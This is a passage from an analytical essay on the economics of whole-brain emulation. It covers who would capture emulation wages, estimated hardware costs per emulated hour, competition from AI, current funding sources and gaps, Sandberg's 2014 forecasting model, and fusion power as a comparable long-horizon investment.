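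The formula has no term for the decades of research behind the first emulation. A company that spent $50 billion on that research would want to charge enough to recover the money, but a rival that spent much less could undercut its price. A rival might spend much less because the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience are mostly the same from one person to the next. Once the first company has worked out those rules and others have learned them, a competitor mainly needs a volunteer and a scan.

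Hanson expected that by the time emulations of 1,000 people were competing for jobs, almost all wages would have fallen to at most about four times the cost of hardware. If hardware costs $10 an hour and human workers earn $100, a company with the only emulation can keep nearly $90 of each hour's pay. Under Hanson's estimate, competition would later cut that pay to at most about $40, leaving no more than about $30 for training, research and profit.

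Scanning somebody brilliant would not help much either. In a passage of the book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson argues that highly skilled emulations would be as plentiful as any others, so most of the extra pay for talent would disappear.

Hanson described some advantages for the first people to be emulated. If scanning a brain costs far more than copying an emulation, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. They would have more experience than newcomers, and employers would already know how well they worked. A group of copies might also agree to limit its numbers to keep its price up, as software companies charge more than an extra download costs them. But the agreement fails if another capable emulation will do the job for less.

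Most of the gain would therefore go to people other than the emulation's developers. Employers and their customers would get cheaper labor, and the owners of computers would collect most of what remained of the wage. Hanson thought ordinary people could also become richer, even after losing their jobs, if they owned shares and property. An investor could get this benefit by owning shares in a broad range of companies, without funding emulation.

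### Whether a company could own an emulation

A developer could keep everything an emulation earned above its running costs if the law treated it as software, but might have no claim on its wages if the law treated it as a person. Most countries forbid owning people, but no court has had to decide whether an emulated human counts as a person. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, and a Utah judge might have to decide whether the ban also covers a copy of a human mind.

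Investors could lend to uploads instead of owning them. Hanson thought a large part of uploads' wages could go to repaying loans if the law allowed it. Lenders might refuse to deal with any copy of a person if another copy had deliberately defaulted, or they might lend to all the copies as a group. These contracts could conflict with rules that protect human workers. In 1911, for example, the US Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law that made it easy to convict workers who took an advance on their wages and then quit. Even if courts enforced the loans, any bank could make them, so the interest would not necessarily go to the company that developed the emulation.

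Owning an emulation (em) would be worth most when free ems earned much more than they cost to run. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Hanson's blog, takes this point from Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom. Landowners had little reason to force peasants to work when free labour cost hardly more than food and housing. That changed in the sixteenth century, when new land in the south made workers scarce and raised their wages. Similarly, if an em costs $10 a year to run and free ems earn $100, criminals will be tempted to copy one and put it to work on a hidden computer. If competition has brought the wage close to $10, there is little to gain by owning an em, legally or illegally.

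Caplan took a darker view in an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), arguing that threats of pain work on people who cannot quit and that owners of emulations would use such threats. Hanson replied that these threats seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour. He did not rule out slavery, but saw no good reason to expect it for most emulations. Caplan also expected employers to copy the most docile workers. Owners of docile workers would lose less to disobedience but would still have to match their competitors' prices.

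Sandberg and Bostrom asked in their 2008 roadmap how secure and long-lasting an early developer's rights would be. Patents offer little help, because one filed in 2026 would expire in 2046, shortly before Schons expects the first human emulation. Secrecy could last longer, but an emulation is a file, so a thief who copied it would have the finished product. Governments might also take some of the return. Hanson advised politicians to tax uploads and their copies rather than ban them, and to give the money to people who lost out.

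An investor needs emulations' wages to stay well above their running costs, courts to give the developer a claim on those wages, and governments not to take most of the money. The first emulation company might have these conditions for a few years, which could be enough to repay its investors if it could hire out many copies cheaply.

### What an hour of emulated work would cost

A memo posted on the web forum LessWrong in 2026 estimates running costs in detail. Its author says the ideas and most of the main text are human work, but an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the appendices, which include the hardware calculation. The arithmetic is easy to check, but several of the assumptions have little published evidence behind them.

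The calculation starts from a fairly detailed brain model described by Zanichelli and colleagues. The model divides each of 86 billion neurons into five electrical compartments, and updates the neurons and their 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times for each second of brain time. This takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second, 98% of them for synapses. An H100, a processor that AI companies have used widely, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ calculations of this kind a second, so the model would need about 209,000 of them. In practice it would need at least 400,000, because the processors would spend most of their time fetching data from memory.

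Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average, so most synapses do nothing during any one update. The program can leave a synapse alone until a spike arrives, then calculate in one step how the synapse has changed since the previous spike. With this shortcut and less precise numbers, about 5,000 processors could do the calculations, even with the slower changes that let a brain learn, which the original model left out.

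But the program also has to keep the state of every synapse in fast memory. Those states take up about 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the emulation would need about 40,000 processors just to store them. The author's central estimate of 20,000 assumes that the program can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves. Nobody has shown this in a detailed brain model.

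At $2 an hour each, 20,000 processors cost $40,000 an hour. At human speed, the emulation would therefore cost 200 times as much as a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. At five times human speed, each hour of work would cost $8,000, or 40 times as much as the professional's. The emulation could not run much faster, because the processors have to exchange results after every update. At ten times human speed, they would have 10 millionths of a second for each update, but calculating the neurons alone would take 11 millionths.

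The table shows how much the answer depends on the model. All the costs are for human speed and use the same $2 price.

| Brain model | H100s needed | Cost per hour | Compared with $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse updated at every step | 400,000 to 1 million | $800,000 to $2 million | 4,000 to 10,000 times |
| Synapses updated only when a spike arrives | 40,000 | $80,000 | 400 times |
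| The same, with many weak synapses deleted | 20,000 | $40,000 | 200 times |
| The same, with most weak synapses deleted | 10,000 | $20,000 | 100 times |
| Hanson's 1994 assumption of 10¹⁵ bits of memory | 1,600 | $3,100 | 16 times |
| Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of 10¹⁵ calculations a second | 15 | $30 | 0.15 times |

Simpler equations for the neurons would hardly change the cost, because memory determines how many processors the emulation needs. The memory required depends on how much the program has to store about each synapse. Hanson's assumption allows about six bits per synapse, and those bits would have to record both the synapse's strength and which neurons it joins.

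The last row is the only one in which emulation is cheaper than a human professional. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given suitable software, rather than how much it would take to copy a particular person's brain. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory, or one byte for every 140 synapses. If a person's memories and habits depend on the strengths of individual synapses, a program that fits in that much memory could not hold them.

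Developers might get closer to Carlsmith's figure by training a small neural network to imitate a full emulation. According to the memo, this could reproduce a person's next few seconds of behaviour but probably wouldn't capture how their beliefs and memories change over months. The result would also be a machine-learning product, and customers might not care whether it was trained on a brain emulation.

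Cheaper hardware could make the business profitable. H100s have too little memory per processor for the job. A machine with more might need only the 5,000 processors required for calculation, and cost $10,000 an hour. Prices will also fall before anyone has an emulation to run. If they halved every two and a half years, the central estimate of $40,000 an hour would fall to about $160 by 2046, which is less than the professional charges.

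At today's costs, though, emulations couldn't compete in the general market for work. Even somebody who earns $50 million for 2,500 hours of work makes $20,000 an hour, half of what it would cost to run an emulation at human speed. There would also be very few emulations. A forecast cited in the memo puts the world's stock of AI processors at the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulated people if the chips were used for nothing else.

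### Competition from AI

Cheaper processors would make AI cheaper as well, so they wouldn't change how many copies of an AI model could run on the hardware for one emulation. By the memo's estimate, a leading model needs 8 to 16 H100s for each running copy, so that hardware could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies. If later models needed 100 processors per copy, it could still run 200.

An emulation would have to do a job far better than an AI model to justify its extra cost, which seems unlikely for most office work. Much of a human brain deals with things like balance, hunger and body temperature. AI developers can leave these functions out, but an emulation has to include them even when the job doesn't need them.

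Hanson's case depends on ems arriving before human-level AI. In *The Age of Em*, he assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* in September 2019, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones. In his 1994 essay, he acknowledged that the upload era could end when AI reached human level on competitively priced hardware. His timetable looks much less plausible now that OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI at a combined rate of more than $100 billion a year.

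AI can reduce the profit from brain emulation long before it matches people at everything. Investors have to estimate what human work will be worth when the emulation is ready, and by then AI may do much of that work for very little. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work that emulations could have done, and wages for the rest stay the same. The company that hoped to keep $500 billion a year could then expect $50 billion, and one year of that profit would be worth about $300 million today instead of $3 billion.

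Wages for the remaining work might fall too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how this could happen if the supply of AI workers grew much faster than the supply of physical capital, such as railways. Each extra worker would have less equipment to use and so would add less to output. In theory, total wages could instead rise, if AI increased output by proportionally more than it reduced the share of output that goes to workers. People who did the last few jobs that AI could not do might become very well paid, and an emulation could compete with them if it were cheap enough.

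Emulation's prospects would improve if AI stopped progressing or governments restricted it. An international ban on more capable AI would leave emulation as one of the few ways to add large amounts of human-level intellectual work. But to fund it, investors would have to expect the ban to last until the emulation was finished and to exempt emulations, which many people would find as alarming as AI.

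### What people would still buy

Some customers would want an emulation because it reproduced a particular person. The clearest example is a customer who hopes to survive as an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom mention back-up copies and "digital immortality" as possible benefits if people accept that an emulation of them would really be them. An AI model that writes like the customer would be no substitute, however cheap it was. The company would also get paid more easily than if it hired out emulations as workers, because it could charge the customer directly without needing a claim on the emulation's wages.

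The company would have few customers at first, because running an emulation continuously at $40,000 an hour costs $350 million a year. If prices fell as far as in the earlier example, the cost in 2046 would be about $1.4 million a year. At that price, 10,000 customers would bring in $14 billion a year, but that would only cover the computing, so the company would have to charge more to make a profit. Hanson expected retired emulations to save money by running slowly. At a hundredth of human speed, an emulation would experience less than four days in a calendar year. But its synapses take up the same amount of memory at any speed, so to save much it would also need to keep most of its state in cheaper memory.

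The first human emulation would probably not meet this demand, because Schons expects it to be a generic human. Later ones would have to be extremely accurate to meet it. Drugs, hormones and small genetic differences can change a person's mood and how they learn, and an emulation with slightly wrong rules for changing its synapses might gradually become somebody else. Because scanning destroys the brain, customers would probably wait until they were dying, and nobody could be scanned twice.

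A company might also pay for the judgement of one person, such as its founder or the scientist who knows a subject best. Several copies of that person could work on different problems at once, and they could go on advising the company after the original died. While the original is alive, however, the emulation would compete with someone who charges far less than $40,000 an hour. After the original's death, it would compete with AI models trained on everything that person wrote and said. Some employers would pay a great deal for that person's opinion, but probably only on a few important decisions, and only if they trusted the copy.

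Researchers would be the most certain customers. Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulations to be an ideal test bed for neuroscience and a way to test ideas in the philosophy of mind. A scientist could start an emulation from the same saved state a hundred times, changing one thing each time, which is impossible with a living brain. Much of this research would produce knowledge that anyone could use, so the buyers would mostly be universities and public agencies with limited budgets. Drug companies could pay more, and might want to try a treatment on thousands of copies of the same patient. If the law treated each copy as a person, the companies would need each copy's consent.

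## How much money emulation gets, and what more would buy

Investors who doubt that a finished emulation would repay them have little reason to fund one, and very few do. Nobody publishes a yearly total of the field's funding. An estimate has to separate money for emulation from money for connectomics, which other neuroscientists also use, and from money for general neuroscience, which includes research on pain and epilepsy and mostly does little for emulation.

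### Who has paid so far

| Project and funder | Dates | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems, seed investors | by 2026 | $3.5 million, as reported | emulation |
| Larval zebrafish dataset (Harvard, Janelia, Google Research) | since 2019 | over $10 million | connectomics, with recordings of the same fish |
| MICrONS, funded by IARPA | from 2016 | $100 million | connectomics, with recordings of the same mouse |
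| E11 Bio, backed by Convergent Research | since 2021 | a share of about $400 million for a dozen organisations | connectomics |
| Wellcome | 2023 | a cost study of a mouse connectome, not a grant | connectomics |
| BRAIN CONNECTS, part of the US BRAIN Initiative | since 2023 | no separate figure in the Initiative's published budget | connectomics |
| Human Brain Project, European Union | 2013 to 2023 | roughly €1 billion | general neuroscience, including brain simulation |
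| US BRAIN Initiative | fiscal years 2022 to 2026 | $620 million, $680 million, $402 million, $321 million, $429 million | general neuroscience |

The figures for MICrONS and the Human Brain Project come from Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, and the zebrafish figure comes from his 2026 essay. Eon's seed round is the only sum in the table that investors gave purely for emulation, and it is the smallest.

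The Human Brain Project came closest to emulation among the public programmes. It took over some of the aims of the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. Schons credits the work with useful tools and data, but several of the original goals were harder to reach than its leaders expected.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, hoped that studying the cortex in detail would lead to better machine learning. That was why it funded MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), one of the largest connectomics projects. Most of the $100 million went on mapping the wiring of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain.

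E11 Bio is a focused research organisation, a non-profit team that works towards a fixed technical goal for a limited time. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* puts the usual starting budget for such teams at $50 million to $100 million over five to seven years. But Convergent Research's $400 million averages about $33 million across a dozen organisations, so E11 may have had less than the usual amount.

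The BRAIN Initiative is much larger, but its budget changes for reasons that have little to do with scientific results. According to *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Congress funds the Initiative partly through the regular budgets of ten NIH institutes. The rest comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different amount in advance for each year. The Act supplied $450 million in 2023 and $91 million in 2025. Cummings (2026) reports that it supplied $195 million of the $429 million budget for 2026, the last year it covers. If Congress does not replace this money, the Initiative's budget will fall by 45%.

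A laboratory that wants to spend ten years mapping a mouse brain faces a financing risk similar to a start-up's, because its next grant may disappear even if the work is going well. Some connectome teams have already lost federal money because of the government's cuts to Harvard, according to a headline in The Transmitter's *Funding and policy*.

The Initiative also does not plan to build an emulation. Its priorities for the next decade are linking its databases, developing treatments for particular brain circuits, studying the human brain directly, and combining neuroscience with AI in research. In The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*, Harvard neurobiologist Joshua Sanes doubted that the United States would achieve even these within ten years if politics continued as it was.

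### What the half-billion dollars counts

The nearest figure to a world total is $0.5 billion a year. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, gives this as the 20-year average for "basic neuroscience". It is therefore not a budget for emulation, although it appears in an appeal for emulation funding.

The figure also looks too low for basic neuroscience. The BRAIN Initiative alone received more than $0.5 billion in both 2022 and 2023. The National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, one of the ten institutes behind the initiative, has a 2026 budget of $2.8 billion, though much of that pays for research on disease.

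Schons gives a different figure in his guide, about $8 billion over ten years ($0.8 billion a year), excluding medical research on the brain. Both figures can be right only if the world spent about $2 billion in the previous ten years, or $0.2 billion a year. A fourfold rise would be surprising for a whole science, but less so if the count consisted mostly of large programmes, since the BRAIN Initiative and the Human Brain Project both began in 2013. This explanation is only a guess, because the summary describes the money as scattered over many small academic grants.

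The LessWrong memo that estimated the price of an hour of emulated work repeats the $0.5 billion figure but notes that it has no citation. The memo adds that the AI model that helped write it suggested $2 billion to $4 billion as more reasonable. That range is no better documented. Basic neuroscience probably receives between $0.5 billion and $4 billion a year, depending mostly on what counts as basic.

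The memo's guess is that emulation itself gets somewhere in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. The size of the field gives a rough check. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of emulation. If each cost $150,000 a year to employ, the figure Schons uses in his connectome budgets, the total would be less than $75 million. A working figure of $30 million a year is consistent with both estimates, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

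### The gap between emulation and AI

The size of the gap depends on what one compares. The four largest technology companies planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. The LessWrong memo uses a rough range of $100 billion to $200 billion a year for AI research and development worldwide. The table divides each amount by a year's spending on emulation and by a low and a mid-range figure for basic neuroscience.

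| AI spending | Against emulation ($30 million) | Against basic neuroscience ($0.5 billion) | Against basic neuroscience ($3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, $725 billion | 24,000 to 1 | 1,450 to 1 | 240 to 1 |
| Research and development, $100 billion to $200 billion | 3,300 to 6,700 to 1 | 200 to 400 to 1 | 33 to 67 to 1 |

The ratio of 24,000 to 1 exaggerates the difference in research effort. Technology companies use many of their data centres to answer requests from customers, which emulation doesn't have, and some of the money has nothing to do with AI. AI research still gets several thousand times as much money as emulation research.

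OpenAI may once have had about as much money a year as the whole emulation field gets now. If it received most of its roughly $130 million in donations before it began taking investors' money in 2019, it had $30 million or $40 million a year. AI in general was already far better funded than that.

### How much of the gap the payoff explains

Emulation's all-or-nothing payoff accounts well for the difference in capital expenditure. Companies build data centres because customers pay to use them, and nobody can yet pay to use an emulation. This contrast also helps explain why companies spend so much on AI research, since a better model brings in more revenue within months.

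The long wait for a product explains much less about governments' funding decisions. Governments pay for a great deal of research that will never produce anything to sell, and the European Union paid for the Human Brain Project. If the wait were the only obstacle to emulation, public agencies could have funded it instead. A fly-sized project would cost about $100 million over several years, which is less than a quarter of the BRAIN Initiative's budget for 2026 alone.

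Two private companies also fit the payoff explanation badly. Flourish, a start-up that hopes to build AI on principles taken from the brain, raised $500 million, more than 140 times Eon's reported seed round. Neither company was selling a finished product. Flourish's investors could expect the company to own its eventual product and sell it in a huge market that already exists, while Eon's investors had to believe in a market that might never appear. Two companies are a very small sample, but the comparison suggests that the size of the payoff and the chance of keeping it matter as well as the timing.

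#### Scientific doubt

Many scientists have not believed that emulation is possible. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, written for the Allen Institute, a brain-research centre in Seattle, Muir (2026) says that for decades most scientists regarded a digital human brain as science fiction. Schons found the idea absurd as recently as 2023, when he read Wellcome's estimate of what a mouse connectome would cost. Public and private funders have doubts too, and the worm connectome of 1986 and the disappointments of the Human Brain Project gave them reasons.

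Some evidence suggests that reducing scientific uncertainty attracts private money. Rezaei and Yao link the rise in venture capital for neuroscience start-ups after 2013 to a larger supply of trained researchers, more innovation, and closer ties with AI and large datasets. They interpret these as signs that public research had reduced technical uncertainty. The start-ups did not need a new kind of payoff to attract more capital, though most had goals much nearer than emulation.

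#### Expected lateness

Some potential funders think emulation will come too late to matter. A person who expects AGI within ten years and wants to influence how it turns out has little reason to pay for a human emulation that would arrive in the 2040s. This objection is separate from the all-or-nothing payoff, because it would apply even if emulation companies earned a modest income along the way.

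Nobody has paid for a full emulation of a fly or a larval fish. Scientific doubt and the lack of a product explain this better than the wait does, since Schons thinks such an emulation is possible in three to eight years, and a venture fund could wait that long. The fund would then have little to sell, although Schons suggests that models of honeybees or mosquitoes might be the first to have real economic value, because bees pollinate crops and mosquitoes spread malaria.

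#### Ethical unease

Ethical objections probably explain little of the present funding gap, though they may become a serious obstacle later. An emulated mammal might suffer, and a human emulation might have rights. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* expects ethical constraints to become more complex as the work moves from insects to mice and people. But these worries hardly apply to mapping a dead fly's brain, and that work is short of money too. Investors have also funded Neuralink, which implants electrodes in living people.

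#### Brain maps as public goods

Published connectomes are public goods, meaning that people can use them without paying and without leaving less for others. A company that paid for one and published it would help its competitors as much as itself.

Schons points to the Human Genome Project, for which economists estimated a 140-fold return on about $8 billion. That estimate counts economic activity throughout the genetics industry, not profit to the project's funders. A private investor would have earned very little from the same spending. This explains well why connectomics lacks private money, and it fits the table of funders, where most of the large sums are public. It cannot explain why governments have not paid for emulation, since governments are supposed to fund public goods.

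#### Nobody ready to spend it

A funder with $100 million might also struggle to find an organisation able to use it. The Human Genome Project involved thousands of scientists at more than 20 institutions. By Schons's count, the MICrONS consortium has about 100 named members, and OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the worm, lists about 125 contributors after a decade. Stephen Larson, who used to lead OpenWorm, said in 2021 that it had depended on other scientists' data and had no influence over what they measured next.

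Few organisations work on brain emulation partly because there is little money for it, so their scarcity cannot be the original cause of the low funding. It may still keep funding low, because large donors see nobody to give to and capable teams see no donor.

Private investors probably avoid emulation largely because it gives them nothing to sell, and because they are unsure whether it will work and who would keep the profits. For governments, scientific doubt and a preference for medical research matter more than the lack of a product. The all-or-nothing payoff therefore explains part of the funding gap, and it probably explains more of why AI gets so much money than of why emulation gets so little.

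### What the projects would cost

| Estimate | Fly or larval fish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole emulation project, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* | low hundreds of millions of dollars | $1 billion or more | $10 billion or more |
| Whole emulation project, Schons | about $100 million | about $1 billion | tens of billions |
| First connectome only, Schons | already exists for the fly | $200 million to $300 million | about $100 billion |
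| Scanning only, LessWrong memo | | | about $4 billion to $100 billion |

Schons warns that the mouse project could cost ten times his estimate, and the human one is at least as uncertain. His figures for humans also appear to conflict, because he puts the first connectome alone at $100 billion, more than the whole emulation. That figure comes from multiplying the cost of a mouse connectome by roughly how many times larger the human brain is. His lower figure for a complete emulation in the 2040s makes sense only if mapping becomes much cheaper by then. A human connectome would cost $86 billion at $1 per neuron, but $8.6 billion at 10 cents, about as much as the Human Genome Project.

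The memo's range for scanning depends on the microscope. Electron microscopes would need about 190,000 microscope-years to scan a human brain and cost around $100 billion. In expansion microscopy, a newer method, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells to many times its original size, so that cheaper light microscopes can resolve the synapses. With faster optics, this method might need only 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion. The lower figure depends on combining those optics with tissue prepared finely enough to trace every neuron, which nobody has done yet. It also leaves out the cost of tracing the neurons and working out how they behave.

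Schons's budget for emulating an insect is the most detailed. It allows $25 million to record 50 whole brains, $50 million to map the same brains, $10 million for a virtual body and experiments on the chemicals that adjust neurons' behaviour, $1 million for a connectome with chemical labels, and $15 million in reserve. He expects that further experiments will be needed to learn how connections grow and disappear and to account fully for those chemicals, but he gives no figure for them. The $100 million therefore leaves out part of what his own definition of a faithful emulation requires.

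### How AI made brain maps cheaper

In 2023 Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. Correcting the computer's tracing mistakes by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion and take about 100,000 person-years. The whole project could last 17 years.

Schons estimates that Google's tracing program lets people check 84 times as much tissue an hour. If costs fell by the same factor, correcting a mouse connectome would cost $83 million to $250 million, about as much as imaging it.

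No one has yet shown that the improvement holds for a whole mouse brain. Even rare errors add up along a long nerve fibre. A fibre one centimetre long passes through about 330,000 sections that are each 30 nanometres thick. If the program lost track of it in 0.001% of them, it would make about three mistakes on that fibre.

E11 Bio is trying to avoid the tracing problem. Its researchers make each neuron produce a random combination of about 20 proteins, then read the combination with glowing antibodies. The combination works like a barcode, so two separate fragments with the same one probably belong to the same cell. People connected with E11 have suggested that the method could produce several mouse connectomes in three years for $150 million. Schons budgets $300 million to $500 million for several connectomes.

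Computing has improved just as quickly. Processing a scan of a mouse brain on 1,000 graphics processors would have taken 226 years in 2022. Schons estimates that it would now take one or two.

Emulation researchers paid for very little of this. Chipmakers improved graphics processors to sell them to other customers, and the tracing programs rely on methods that the AI industry developed for its own purposes. Some of the money spent on machine learning therefore speeds up emulation, even though the financial argument is that emulation loses out on that money. It may have helped connectomics more than any grant in the table.

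### Work that goes faster with money

The argument's fourth premise is that more money makes a technology arrive sooner. How much sooner depends on the work's funding elasticity, which is how far extra money speeds it up. A simple version of the relationship is

T = F + W/m.

Here T is the total time, F is the time taken by steps that no budget can shorten, W is the time the rest of the work would take at today's budget, and m is the new budget divided by today's.

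Suppose that emulation would take 40 years at its present budget, and that more money could not shorten 15 of those years. Ten times the money would cut the total to 17.5 years. A hundred times the money would cut it to 15.25, and giving emulation AI's research budget would save only another three months. These numbers are invented, but in any project with a large fixed part, the first large increase in funding saves most of the time that money can save.

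Very little of the time needed to scan a brain is fixed, so more equipment would shorten it. The LessWrong memo divides a human brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block takes four or five days to swell, stain and photograph, but laboratories can process thousands at once. On the memo's assumptions, 16,000 microscopes could finish in a year and 64,000 in three months. The only limit on speed would be the chemical preparation, which takes several weeks.

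More money buys more computing in much the same way, at least until communication between processors becomes the limit. It also buys more data storage, which a project would need because the raw images of one human brain would fill about a billion terabytes.

### Work that may not

Recording from living brains is harder to speed up. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that the amount of data researchers can collect has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. The best recordings from mice now capture about a million neurons 20 times a second. Schons's target for a whole mouse brain is 70 million neurons 200 times a second, which is 700 times as much data. Reaching that target at fivefold growth per decade would take about 40 years.

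More laboratories might improve on this trend, but they would still face physical obstacles. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can't image deep inside it, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. To train a program that infers activity from wiring and chemistry rather than measuring it directly, researchers would need both recordings and maps of the same pieces of brain.

Nobody knows how much training data this would take. Schons measures it in cubic millimetres of brain multiplied by hours of recording, and says it could take 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of these units. If researchers recorded each cubic millimetre for ten hours, they would need between 10 and 1,000 cubic millimetres. At the price he hopes for, $0.5 million to $5 million per cubic millimetre, the data would cost between $5 million and $5 billion. He suggests first spending $50 million to $100 million to find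 out whether the approach works at all, and more money would bring that result sooner but couldn't change it.

The least understood task is working out how neurons change. When a person learns, some synapses grow stronger and others weaken or disappear, over minutes to weeks. Microscopes sharp enough to show every synapse in a brain work only on dead tissue, so researchers cannot photograph the same brain before and after it learns.

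Researchers can instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then kill them at different times to see what has changed. The LessWrong memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature, but a large budget would pay for many batches at once. The bigger risk is that neurons in a dish may follow different rules from neurons in a brain, where sleep, stress and hormones all affect learning. If so, even a hundred million measurements might not show how neurons in a brain change.

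An emulation project might discover that its rules are wrong only after building an emulation and watching it drift from the original brain over months. The researchers would then have to change the rules and start again, and each attempt would wait for the results of the last. More money would let them test several rules at once, but that helps only if one of them is right.

### Sandberg's model of 2014

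Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when brain emulation might arrive, given some of these uncertainties. His model drew random values for the quantities he was unsure about, calculated the result, and repeated this 100,000 times.

In each one, the program first chose how detailed the emulation had to be, usually close to a full electrical model of each neuron, which determined how much computing power it needed. It then chose a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. To predict the price of computing, it fitted an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical prices, so predicted progress eventually levelled off.

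Serious research on scanning began at a random time within 30 years. A working scanner usually followed about a decade later, with a standard deviation of ten years. The program also chose a date by which neuroscientists could turn a scan into a working model, and gave this a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrived when the last of the three was ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

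Among the simulated futures in which emulation arrived, it came by 2064 in 50% and before 2040 in 2.4%. In 20% of all the futures, computers never became powerful enough. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Money has a limited effect in this model because the budget pays only for computing. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a project with a thousand times the budget can afford the hardware about 20 years sooner. But in the 43% of cases where scanning or neuroscience is the last to be ready, a larger budget doesn't change the arrival date. Sandberg suggested that later versions should include a budget for scanning.

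He also warned readers not to take the predictions too seriously, because the model mostly combined his own guesses. Its results were also sensitive to the data. With an older set of computer prices, 51% of the futures never had enough computing power, and neuroscience became the most common bottleneck in the rest.

The model is now mainly of historical interest. Since 2014 the AI industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the kind of hardware that was most often the last requirement to be met in the futures Sandberg modelled. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. If that is right, dedicated funding for emulation matters more now than it did in the model, because it would pay for data that nobody else has much reason to collect.

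### Whether money could change the order

The fourth premise has strong support in machine learning, where larger budgets have produced more capable models for years. For emulation, it probably holds for the next few hundred million dollars. An extra $100 million would be several times the field's annual budget, and researchers working on flies and fish could use it immediately.

It is much less clear that funding decides which technology comes first. Schons's date of the late 2040s for a human emulation already assumes generous funding for the earlier stages and no major setbacks. So a donor who supplied everything he asks for would still be aiming for the 2040s, while the LessWrong memo predicts AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10.

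The same author thinks that hundreds of billions of dollars would bring emulation forward meaningfully, but does not expect anyone to spend that much before AGI. Smaller sums look less useful because AGI, if it arrived first, could quickly redo most of the earlier research, and a human emulation might follow in a year or so. The memo estimates that an extra $100 million spent now would shorten the time from AGI to emulation by only about a week. This rests on a guess that everything the field discovers before AGI would save three months at most. Recordings that take ten years to collect from living animals could save more than three months, because even a very capable AI would have to wait for the animals.

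## Technologies that investors funded long before they earned anything

Private investors have put billions of dollars into fusion power, new drugs, quantum computers and AI companies with no products, none of which could earn much until the technology worked. These projects test the premise that investors prefer technologies that earn money at each stage, and show what investors accept in place of early sales.

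### Fusion power

A fusion reactor heats hydrogen until its nuclei join and release energy. Engineers measure progress by Q, the energy released by fusion divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. Only one machine has achieved a Q above 1 (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). In December 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility, a US government laboratory, delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

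A fusion reactor with a Q of 1 would still have no electricity to sell. Suppose a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and half of the electricity used for heating reaches the fuel. For each unit of energy delivered to the fuel, the plant uses two units of electricity, fusion releases Q units of energy, and the plant generates 0.4 × (Q + 1) units of electricity. It generates enough electricity to power its own heating only when Q reaches 4. A few fusion companies sell by-products such as magnets or medical isotopes, but none has sold fusion power.

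Investors have funded fusion anyway. The 56 companies surveyed by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*. That was the most in the survey's six years and brought their total to $14.24 billion. Some of this was public money. In the European Union, public bodies supplied about a third of the funding, according to Fusion for Energy's *Investment in fusion private sector initiatives reaches 13 billion EUR*.

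Fusion investors have waited a long time. TAE Technologies started in 1998 and had raised $1.79 billion by June 2026. That month, The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* reported that no fusion company had reached breakeven. The best-funded company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026), has raised $4 billion since 2018 and plans to supply the grid in the early 2030s. Its first investors will have waited at least 12 years for it to sell any power, which is longer than most venture funds last.

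Investors could commit their money in stages. In September 2021 Commonwealth and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology successfully tested a magnet strong enough to make a much smaller reactor possible. Commonwealth raised $1.8 billion later that year, $863 million in 2025 and $1 billion in July 2026, so more than 90% of its money came after the test. Investors can now visit the site and watch the company assemble SPARC, the machine it hopes will reach a Q above 1.

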